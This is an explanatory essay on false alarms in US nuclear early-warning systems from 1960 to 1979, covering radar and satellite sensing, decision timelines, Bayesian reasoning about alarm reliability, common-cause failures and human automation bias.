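# Human Judgement and Automation Bias in Nuclear Early Warning: The False Alarms and What They Teach

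## How missile warning works and how far an alarm should be believed

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to the people who decide on a response. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. The United States and Russia still run theirs, and China now has early-warning satellites. Since 1960 the American and Soviet (later Russian) systems have several times reported an attack when there was none. These false alarms have come from sensors, computers, test data and human error. Each time, people had minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. None of the false alarms has led anyone to launch a nuclear weapon.

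Judging those decisions requires knowing who receives which information, at what minute, and how likely a warning is to be true when it arrives.

### From rocket plume to president

A burning rocket motor gives off intense infrared radiation, which satellites can detect shortly after launch. The US Defense Support Program satellites began doing this in the early 1970s. Their replacement, the Space-Based Infrared System, has been going into orbit since 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some minutes after launch, once the missile has climbed into view, ground-based radars detect the missile itself rather than its heat. A computer can then use the radar track to work out the launch point and the likely point of impact.

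US practice is to look for both infrared and radar evidence of an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service describes it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The two sensors are prone to different false alarms. Reflected sunlight can resemble a rocket plume in infrared satellite data, but it returns no radar echo. A spent rocket body falling out of orbit does return an echo, but it has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

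*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant (Marsh, 1985), traces what happens to a signal after that. The satellite relays it to a ground station, where a computer interprets it and shows the result to an operator. The computer also sends a message to the command posts, which check that it came from the station. Meanwhile, the sensors keep tracking the object and sending updates. Nobody could do this by hand in the time available. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Brown (1980) defended a "semi-automated" system for that reason, but conceded that the automated parts would sometimes produce misleading indications.

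Around 1980, four US command posts received the warning data. NORAD, the North American warning command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had its post in Nebraska. The other two were the Pentagon's National Military Command Center (NMCC) and its alternate in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who had investigated the system, describes what each post received. The satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars, which watch for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), fed all four posts directly, and NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of the same data. All other sensors, including the northern radars that would confirm an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), reported only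 to NORAD, so the other posts saw only NORAD's version of their data.

NORAD checked a warning in several ways before judging it. According to Marsh, one centre in the mountain telephoned the sensor site to ask whether its own display showed the launch. Another compared the object with the more than 4,000 already in space, a third looked for solar activity, and a fourth supplied intelligence. NORAD's commander then assessed the warning with either high or low confidence. High confidence normally meant that two different types of sensor had detected the same launch.

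The assessment goes to the president, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Military leaders advise, but the president does not need their agreement, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority.

### How many minutes there are

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. An SLBM fired from near the coast may take half that or less. Marsh divided a 30-minute ICBM flight and a 12-minute SLBM flight into steps. The table gives the resulting estimates in minutes after launch, except for the last two rows, which give the time left over.

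| Step | ICBM | SLBM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report with launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
| Computer labels the launch a threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar gives a second detection | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Time left for the president, if forces need 3 minutes to launch | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| Time left for the president, if forces need 6 minutes to launch | 14 to 18 | 0 |

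Encoding, sending, checking and carrying out a launch order takes three minutes when nothing goes wrong. Marsh thought six minutes more realistic, to allow for the "shock, confusion, dismay, denial" that a real order would cause.

Other estimates leave the president much less time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put it at under ten minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, understood it to be three to seven minutes, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Marsh's estimate is probably higher partly because it gives the president nearly all the remaining time, when some of that time would go to reaching the president and explaining the situation. Marsh's model also assumes that communications keep working throughout. The disagreement hardly matters for a submarine attack, because on any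 of these estimates the radar confirmation may come too late to use.

### Three postures

These deadlines apply only to a government that wants to fire before the attacking warheads land. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles on sensor data alone, before any attacking warhead has exploded. Launch under attack, in the strict sense, means launching during the attack but after the first detonations are certain. Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack and then firing back with whatever weapons survive.

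American usage is looser and more confusing. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both launch on warning and launch under attack during the Cold War as firing after sensors have detected an attack but before any warhead has landed. Marsh's thesis instead defines launch on warning as acting on one family of sensors, and launch under attack as waiting until two agree. Neither requires a detonation. In American documents, the country's "launch-under-attack option" therefore usually means the option to fire on sensor data.

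The argument for a quick launch is that missiles in silos are fixed targets. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, pointed out in 1959 that a sensor able to detect a Soviet launch would give time to fire US missiles "before they are destroyed". Harold Brown argued in 1970, years before becoming defense secretary, that the mere possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet strike on the silos look like a poor gamble.

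The objection to launching missiles on warning also came early. Before the first missile-warning radars were ready, the staff of the National Security Council wrote a study, since published by the National Security Archive, which noted that a bomber can turn round in flight but a missile cannot be called back. The staff doubted that US doctrine would ever permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

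As McNamara's remark suggests, a president can wait to find out whether an attack is real if enough weapons will survive it. Submarines at sea and bombers in the air make waiting possible today, and the Congressional Research Service lists delay among the president's options. Defenders of prompt launch reply that having both options strengthens deterrence without obliging anyone to use the fast one. The Reagan administration took a similar position. Its policy was not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) argue in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* that the choice among postures depends in part on how reliable the warning is.

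### The three conferences

Around 1980, the four US command posts judged warnings through three kinds of conference call, which give some idea of that reliability. A Missile Display Conference brought together the duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its members could order steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president.

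Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159, about twelve a day, in the first half of 1980. Officers held these to deal with things that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, including changes to the sensors. They held another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, because a detection looked as if it might threaten North America. Only four warnings in those eighteen months reached a Threat Assessment Conference, and nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

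The four alarms had different causes. In October 1979 a rocket body about to fall out of orbit registered on a radar as a missile launch. The next month simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computers. In March 1980 the Soviet Union actually fired four submarine missiles for troop training, and the predicted impact area of one of them looked odd. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused the fourth alarm.

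Any estimate of risk depends heavily on which of these events count as false alarms. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded from NORAD's figures that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about an even chance of producing a false alarm bad enough to trigger a strategic attack. Marsh had already objected to related work by Sennott and Crissey because it counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, although operators routinely resolve nearly all of them. That objection looks right for peacetime, since 76 of the 78 possible threats in 1979 went no further than a display conference. It is weaker for a crisis, when officers might be less willing to dismiss an unexplained signal. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, therefore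 treat an unresolved display conference as a serious warning in a crisis but not in peacetime.

### Why a sensor that misses nothing must raise false alarms

The satellites of 1980 compared each infrared source with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, as Hart and Goldwater explained. If the software flagged every source brighter than some threshold, a high threshold would miss the few real plumes that are faint, perhaps because of cloud, and one low enough to catch them all would also flag a lot of reflected sunlight. As long as plumes and reflections overlap in brightness, no threshold eliminates both errors, and moving it reduces one only by increasing the other. A better sensor can shrink the overlap, and a second sensor of a different type can resolve many of the doubtful cases.

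In a 2011 instruction, US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role, treats the rate of "anomalous" reports as adjustable but accepts that the potential for them "can never be eliminated" (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). The instruction balances speed against false reports differently for different users. Troops within range of short-range missiles have very little time to take cover, so their warning system puts speed first and tolerates more false reports. Strategic warning, which might lead to a nuclear launch, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that real information can often meet that standard.

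So the people in the command posts work with a machine that is sometimes wrong by design, and they can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. An officer shows it by acting on a wrong prompt, such as taking a count of incoming missiles as fact because it is on the screen, or by overlooking signs of trouble because the screen shows no missiles. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated output that is reliable. An officer who has sat through thousands of conferences that found no threat might dismiss a warning of a real attack.

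Whether an officer who disbelieves a very reliable sensor is showing algorithm aversion depends on what "reliable" means, which some arithmetic can help clarify.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system produces two serious false alarms a year. These numbers are illustrative. The false-alarm rate is realistic, since Marsh's table shows two Threat Assessment Conferences each year from 1978 to 1980, but the chance of attack is a guess.

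Over 100,000 days (about 274 years), one would expect a single attack and roughly 548 false alarms. Only one of about 549 alarms would be real, so when an officer faces an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 0.2%. Almost every alarm is false, even though the sensor detects nearly every attack, because attacks are much rarer than faults. The base rate is how often real attacks occur, regardless of whether there is an alarm.

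Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence:

odds of attack after a signal = odds before it × (chance of the signal if there is an attack ÷ chance of the signal if there is none)

Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 100,000. The chance of an alarm on a given day is 0.99 if there is an attack and 2/365, or about 0.0055, if there is none. The first figure is about 181 times the second, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 181. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 550.

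Suppose a second, independent sensor, such as a radar, confirms 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000. Its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, which raises the probability from 0.2% to about 63%. This increase is the case for dual phenomenology, but with these inputs more than a third of confirmed warnings would still be false.

If a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, so that the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the first alarm alone raises the probability of a real attack to about 15%.

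| Evidence | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor raises an alarm | 0.2% | 15% |
| Independent second sensor confirms it | 63% | 99% |
| Independent second sensor should detect an attack by now but shows nothing | under 0.01% | 0.9% |

The last row shows why a silent radar is strong evidence against an attack, but the words "by now" matter. Until a missile has climbed into the radar's view, the radar shows nothing whether or not an attack is coming, so its silence is not evidence either way. Marsh estimates that a missile comes into view between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. Waiting that long is the most useful thing a decision maker can do, but against an SLBM it may use up all the time available for a launch on warning.

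The 63% is not very reliable as a number because it depends heavily on the assumed daily chance of attack. If that chance were 1 in a million, the same two sensors would give about 15%, and if it were 1 in 10,000 they would give about 94%. There is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to choose between these assumptions. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this as a central difficulty of the method: the probabilities are imprecise because the evidence behind them is thin, and it is not obvious how a prudent decision maker should handle that imprecision when the possible mistake is an accidental nuclear war. The ordering of the cases is much more reliable than the percentages. A lone alarm on a quiet day is very probably false under any of these assumptions, so an officer has good reason to doubt it. That doubt would be hard to defend if two independent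 sensors had confirmed the alarm during a crisis.

NORAD's rule for crises does not fit this arithmetic well. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general estimate of whether an enemy is preparing to attack), and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence. Barrett and colleagues, who quote Blair, point out that in a crisis the intelligence is already positive, so a single sensor would be enough. On the illustrative figures, the chance that such an alarm meant a real attack would be 15%. For one alarm to raise it to even 50%, the daily chance of attack would have to be about 1 in 180. Blair also found that in a crisis NORAD would have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it, so a breakdown could have been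 taken as confirmation.

### When two channels are really one

The case for requiring a second sensor assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. In Marsh's calculation, six Threat Assessment Conferences in six years amount to one serious false alarm a year, so a president who launched on a single unconfirmed warning might face the occasion for an accidental war every year. If a launch required two separate false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes during an ICBM warning, the expected wait would be about 19,467 years. Marsh regarded that as a minimum, because the two alarms would also have to come from different families of sensors and agree on where the missiles were going. But the calculation treats the alarms as unconnected, so the estimate does not hold if one fault can produce both.

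Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault corrupts several channels at once so that they seem to confirm each other. For example, if two screens are fed by the same computer, both show missiles whether the attack is real or the computer has wrongly reported a launch. Because the second screen is about as likely to show missiles in either case, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the odds barely change. On an ordinary day the probability of a real attack stays at 0.2%, however many screens agree. A second screen is useful mainly for exposing a fault in the first screen itself.

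Partial sharing does nearly as much harm. In the earlier example, the radar wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000. If 1 in every 100 false alarms starts in a component that the satellite and radar channels share, and so appears in both, the chance of a false confirmation rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The probability of attack after a confirmed alarm falls from 63% to about 14%. If shared faults account for 1 false alarm in 10, the probability of attack falls below 2%.

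In 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack with data straight from the sensors. For radar confirmation of an ICBM attack, however, they had only what NORAD sent, so agreement among the three command posts would still have rested on a single source. Newer equipment has not removed the problem. Hayes observes that the strategic warning system shares satellites and ground stations with a faster regional system that tolerates more false reports, so one bad component or wrong setting could affect both.

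## The Moon, a dead line and a solar storm: radar alarms of the 1960s

For most of the 1960s, warning of an ICBM attack came only from the large radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and, from 1963, Fylingdales in England. The United States had no operational infrared warning satellite in orbit until 1971, so officers who doubted a radar warning had to find some other way to check it.

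SAC could respond to a warning by preparing its bombers for takeoff, which committed the country to very little. BMEWS gave about 15 minutes' warning, and in the early 1960s SAC kept half its bombers ready to take off within that time. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, points out that SAC could launch bombers even on an ambiguous warning because they can be recalled.

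### Thule, 5 October 1960

The Thule radar had been operating for only a few days when a level-five alarm, then the highest level, appeared at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study by Ray, attributes the alarm to the rising Moon.

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse, timing the echo, and multiplying half the delay by the speed of light. Thule's search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 km), and an echo from that distance takes 31 thousandths of a second to return. By then, any echo from a target within range has come back, so the radar can send its next pulse and the equipment can time each echo from the most recent one.

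The Moon is about 240,000 miles away, so its echo took 2.6 seconds, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explained. By then the radar had sent many more pulses. If it sent one every 40 thousandths of a second, for example, an echo returning after 2.61 seconds would arrive 10 thousandths of a second after the 65th later pulse. If the radar timed the echo from that pulse, the Moon would appear to be 1,500 km away, well within the range at which a missile might show up.

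A radar built to find warheads a few thousand miles away could detect the Moon because the Moon is so large. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, and the Moon is about 83 times as far away as the edge of the radar's range, so its echo is nearly 50 million times weaker than it would be at that edge. But the Moon's disc covers more than nine trillion square metres, which more than makes up for the distance even though its surface reflects radio waves poorly.

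The Moon's slow climb distinguished it from a missile. Each search radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. At a range of 2,000 miles, the fans are about 120 miles apart, so a missile climbing at two miles a second would take about a minute to cross between them. According to Ray, the Moon took 20 minutes.

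NORAD's display could show the predicted impact areas and the minutes left until the next impact. No impact predictions followed this alarm, and Ray gives that as the reason NORAD's staff treated it as false. Wainstein and colleagues agree, and add that SAC also treated it as false. Neither history names the officer who made the decision or records how long it took.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Neither official history contains that figure, and Ray records only an alarm level, which is not a probability. Wright acknowledges that accounts differ on whether the officers were calm or close to panic. *Time* described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways, that lasted until the engineer Brainerd Holmes was woken at home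 and worked out the cause over the telephone.

Other retellings are even more dramatic. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* reproduces one in which aircraft scrambled, crews fuelled missiles, and 20 minutes passed before anyone thought of the Moon. It mistakenly calls the radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska. The 20 minutes may be a garbled version of the time the Moon took to pass between the fans. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Slemon, calls off the alert, reasoning that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week for a meeting of the United Nations, so someone may well have made the point. But the missing impact predictions were reason enough to doubt the alarm. The calmer version is also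 better supported, because it appears in two classified histories written for official readers.

Thule did not yet have the equipment best suited to settling such doubts, a tracking radar that would follow individual objects and reduce false alarms. A spending limit had delayed the planned radar, and construction began only that month. The original 1957 requirement had called for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of it does not mention the Moon.

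Engineers soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment near the antennas registered in only one of the radar's two fans, and NORAD's staff dismissed those reports fairly easily. Satellites and their fragments were a harder problem because they triggered alarms in both fans, as a missile would. A modification in July 1961 dealt with them.

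### The silence of 24 November 1961

Four months later, SAC headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with both NORAD and the warning radars. No radar had reported a missile, and the dead lines were the only sign of trouble.

Silence could mean an attack because the radars and NORAD were obvious first targets. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could black out or destroy BMEWS, but the United States could treat the loss as a possible sign of attack, which would make surprise harder. Single lines also failed for ordinary reasons, and Ray mentions fishing trawlers cutting the undersea cables. Losing every line at once seemed too unlikely to be an accident, because the lines supposedly ran by separate routes.

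The two routes from the radar at Thule and the two from Clear were separate for most of their length, but all four ended in Colorado Springs. One route from Thule ran by undersea cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other, fully working for only ten weeks, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, then continued overland.

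The Air Force had also rejected a plan to send the radars' attack data straight to SAC, so SAC received it through NORAD. At least for that data, losing contact with NORAD also cut SAC off from the radars, so the second loss was no further evidence of an attack. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* traces the whole failure to one AT&T switch in Colorado, whose common-cause failure made thousands of miles of duplicate cable and radio useless.

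By the usual account, SAC ordered its alert bomber crews to start their engines and wait. That month SAC had begun keeping armed bombers in the air at all times, and it sent two a day to watch the Thule radar. One of these crews radioed the site directly and found it intact, and SAC stood its bombers down. The crew could answer the most important question, whether Thule still existed, because their radio did not depend on the failed switch.

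The airborne observers also created a danger. In January 1968 a B-52 on the Thule watch crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the air base with four nuclear bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asks what SAC would have concluded if the aircraft had hit the radar site. The crash would have cut off the radar's signal and killed the crew responsible for explaining why it had stopped.

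SAC cannot have lost contact with three radar sites in 1961, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and many others say, because one of the three, Fylingdales, did not begin operating until September 1963. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung also writes that only the bomber's call averted "a response". If that means a nuclear strike, it is a considerable overstatement, because the order was only to start engines and wait.

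### Moorestown and the Cuban missile crisis

BMEWS faced north and could not have detected missiles fired from Cuba. After American spy planes found Soviet missiles there in October 1962, the Air Force turned three radars towards the island in an improvised network called Falling Leaves. The radars, two of which normally tracked satellites, were at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Georgia.

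The National Security Archive says the network's false alarms were almost unknown for many years. NORAD's history of those six months covers the entire crisis in six of its 88 pages, according to an American Historical Association article. Sagan's book is the main account of what went wrong.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They expected it to strike near Tampa at 9:02, a time also given in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, staff were checking the software and displays with a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and appeared on their radar.

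They rechecked the data, which seemed to confirm the attack, but the recheck was a weak test because it relied on the same radar and computer. According to Sagan, the other radars that could have confirmed or contradicted the report were not working. Moorestown also had not received its usual notice of passing satellites, because the unit that supplied it had been busy with other crisis work.

Waiting resolved the alarm within minutes. Nobody at NORAD had ordered a response by 9:02, nothing exploded at Tampa, and the operators then found their mistake. Unlike the Thule alarm, this one predicted a time and place of impact, so NORAD could test it by letting the time pass. If the missile had been real, Tampa might have suffered from the delay, but one missile could not have destroyed the American forces that would respond to it.

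Some retellings say the operators reported a nuclear attack. Radar can show where a missile is going but not what it is carrying, so the operators would have been assuming that the warhead was nuclear, which was a natural assumption that week.

Falling Leaves produced another false alarm that afternoon. Laredo had only just joined the network when its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. Sagan found that NORAD's officers thought the report came from Moorestown, which they considered more reliable, and that Moorestown did not correct them. Again no impact followed, and NORAD gave the report little weight. Falling Leaves was only days old, and Alan Phillips writes in a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that false alarms are more likely with any new system.

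Sagan describes several other errors from the same crisis:

- On 25 October a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they had reason to believe it. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The intruder was probably a bear.
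- On 26 October the Air Force launched a Titan II missile from Florida on a test flight without telling Moorestown. The radar crew worried until they had plotted enough of its course to see that it was not going to land in the United States. After that, the Air Force arranged to warn the radar sites about test launches.
- The same day, SAC test-fired an Atlas missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where crews had been fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles. Here the risk was that the Soviet Union would misread the launch.

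In the first two cases, the confusion arose between American units, and one telephone call beforehand would have prevented the Titan scare. Test data got into a live warning system again in 1979, on a much larger scale.

### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 the BMEWS radars picked up intense radio noise that looked like deliberate jamming, which American commanders regarded as a possible act of war. By then all three BMEWS sites were working, and NORAD had accepted a major upgrade of the system eight days earlier. The United States was fighting in Vietnam, and war would break out in the Middle East two weeks later.

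The noise came from the Sun. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, reconstruct the day from scientific records and the memories of people involved. A group of sunspots produced three flares that afternoon, along with a solar radio burst that was, at some frequencies, the strongest yet recorded. Nobody measured the burst at 440 MHz, the radars' operating frequency, but the levels recorded at higher and lower frequencies make very strong noise there "virtually certain".

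A radar can detect an echo only if it stands out from the background noise, so a strong enough burst of radio noise hides real targets. In late May the Sun stays low in the Arctic sky almost all day, and the BMEWS antennas pointed low over the same horizon. Basic calculations of the Sun's position show that it was in view of all three sites, and Thule was particularly well aligned with it. The Sun could therefore interfere with all three radars at once, although interference at sites thousands of miles apart might suggest a coordinated enemy.

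Forecasters who could recognise this were already working inside Cheyenne Mountain. The Air Force had opened a solar forecasting centre in the autumn of 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved it next to NORAD's commanders and staffed it around the clock. On 23 May, an observatory in New Mexico watched the eruption in visible light as it happened, while another in Massachusetts observed it in radio waves. The forecasters could use these observations to explain the interference while it was happening, but not to predict it, because light and radio waves from a flare reach the Earth together, about eight minutes after they leave the Sun.

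Colonel C. K. Anderson's staff, particularly Major Donald Sherry and Captain Lee Snyder, used the observations to persuade senior officers at NORAD that the Sun was the likely cause. The explanation then went to SAC and the Pentagon. British radar operators had made the same mistake in the Second World War, when they took solar noise for enemy jamming, but in 1967 NORAD had people on duty who knew to look for it.

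It is less clear how close the commanders came to doing something dangerous. Knipp and colleagues conclude that crews had positioned bombers for take-off but did not launch them. The researchers do not give the exact time of that decision. The main burst lasted about an hour, and the flares continued on and off for about five hours.

The study argues that launching the bombers would have been very provocative, and that they would have been hard to recall because the storm was also disrupting SAC's long-range radio. It adds that crews had orders to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. This is doubtful, because Wainstein and colleagues describe bombers taking off under "positive control", without any premature commitment to strike. Under that procedure, crews turned back unless they received a valid order to go on, so they should have returned in a radio blackout. The more serious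 danger was probably that Soviet commanders would see a bomber fleet taking off and have only minutes to guess why.

The solar burst is well documented, but there is much less evidence of a nuclear near miss. A 1995 presentation, drawing on Air Force documents from the early 1980s, refers to a "near incident" and to "uninformed decisions" by other agencies, without saying what they were. The evidence that the forecasters helped calm the situation comes largely from their colleagues' memories and from online tributes to Anderson after his death in 2015. Allan Ramsay, who co-wrote the study, had been the forecasting unit's scientific officer and helped write its first manual, so he knew the work well but was not a neutral judge of its importance. No detailed accounts from the individual SAC bases exist, and Knipp said in EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* only that some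 crews seem to have gone as far as the runway. The headline *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) therefore overstates the evidence.

The Air Force expanded its solar forecasting after the storm. In July 2002 a newly opened Air Force centre warned of strong radio bursts from a solar flare. A NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning its screens had shown incoming objects that were not there.

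## Exercises mistaken for attacks: NORAD in 1979 and Hawaii in 2018

The best way to test a warning system is to feed it a realistic imitation of an attack, but someone may mistake it for a real one. This had happened on a small scale at Moorestown in 1962. On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack of about 1,400 missiles appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon.

### Six minutes on 9 November

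Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memo later that month. The memo and its covering notes are in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. William Odom, an army colonel, was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser.

At about 10:50 a.m. Washington time, a test scenario appeared on the missile-warning display inside Cheyenne Mountain. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they were designed to do. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack. At the Pentagon, the senior duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that would have brought in the president.

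Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that a real attack could not have produced. They received some sensor data directly and could compare it with what NORAD was sending them. NORAD's display showed more than 200 SLBMs on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none. The warning satellites were also working and had registered no matching launches. NORAD's own staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute. In less than six minutes the conference had concluded that there was no attack.

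NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft left Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the defense secretary, according to the National Security Archive. Brown counted both launches among the errors to be corrected. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false almost from the start. If so, either the takeoff orders went out in the first moments, or nobody held the aircraft back once doubts arose.

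Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted too. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's version is the better documented, and he had access to the records and wrote within days, but he was also defending his own department. According to a National Security Archive headline on a later collection of documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". This contradicts Brown's memo, and the headline probably omits the word "no" by mistake.

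### Why the screen was hard to dismiss

Most of the earlier false alarms contained some clue that they were false. The Moon rose too slowly to be a missile, and the Thule computer predicted no impacts. The faulty chip of June 1980 would later produce missile counts that made little sense. The test scenario had no such clues, because it was designed to make NORAD's computers behave as they would in a war. Wright describes it as showing the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The officers had practised for this attack, so their training helped them to recognise it but not to tell it from an exercise.

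By Bayes' rule, the realism of the display was almost no evidence of a real attack, because a good simulation would also produce a detailed and consistent picture of a Soviet attack. The same missiles appeared at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate command post in Maryland. Wright notes that this made a local glitch look unlikely, but all four displays depended on the NORAD computers that held the test data, so their agreement did not help distinguish an attack from a simulation.

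The officers needed evidence that had not passed through those computers, and the direct lines from the sensors supplied it. This check worked partly because the simulated missiles entered the system after the sensors and so did not affect the raw data. If someone had fed a simulated launch into a satellite's ground station instead, the direct lines would have carried it to all four posts. The data there would have matched NORAD's version, leaving the radars as the only check.

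It also helped that the real sensors detected no missiles. Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. This was plausible, since the Soviet training launch that caused the March 1980 alarm came only four months later. An officer who checked the sensors during such a launch would have found a real missile, but not the 1,400 shown in the false warning.

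Sagan adds that a crisis might have made officers more willing to believe the warning. Wright thinks low tension between the superpowers encouraged scepticism in November, but the National Security Archive describes relations as already strained by then. They became much worse in December, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### The "wrong tape"

NORAD was using the simulation to test its main computer system, 427M, when the data was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". According to press reports at the time, which drew on Pentagon briefings, someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Wright and many others repeat this account, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. There may well have been a tape, since a State Department telegram to NATO refers to a "test tape" and a "recorded test scenario". However, there is no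 good evidence that a technician picked up the wrong one.

NORAD never found out exactly what had happened. Its commander acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the "precise mode of failure". In March 1980 General James Hartinger, who by then held the post, was still unsure whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or combination of both". At the White House, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" in a note printed in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of declassified documents.

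Brown nevertheless assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The rule was sensible but relied on people following it, and NORAD did not yet know how the data had reached the main system.

When Hart visited NORAD after the alarm, he asked why anyone was testing software on the computers used to detect a nuclear attack. The officers replied that NORAD had already recommended a separate computer for testing, but that the request had failed for "lack of funds".

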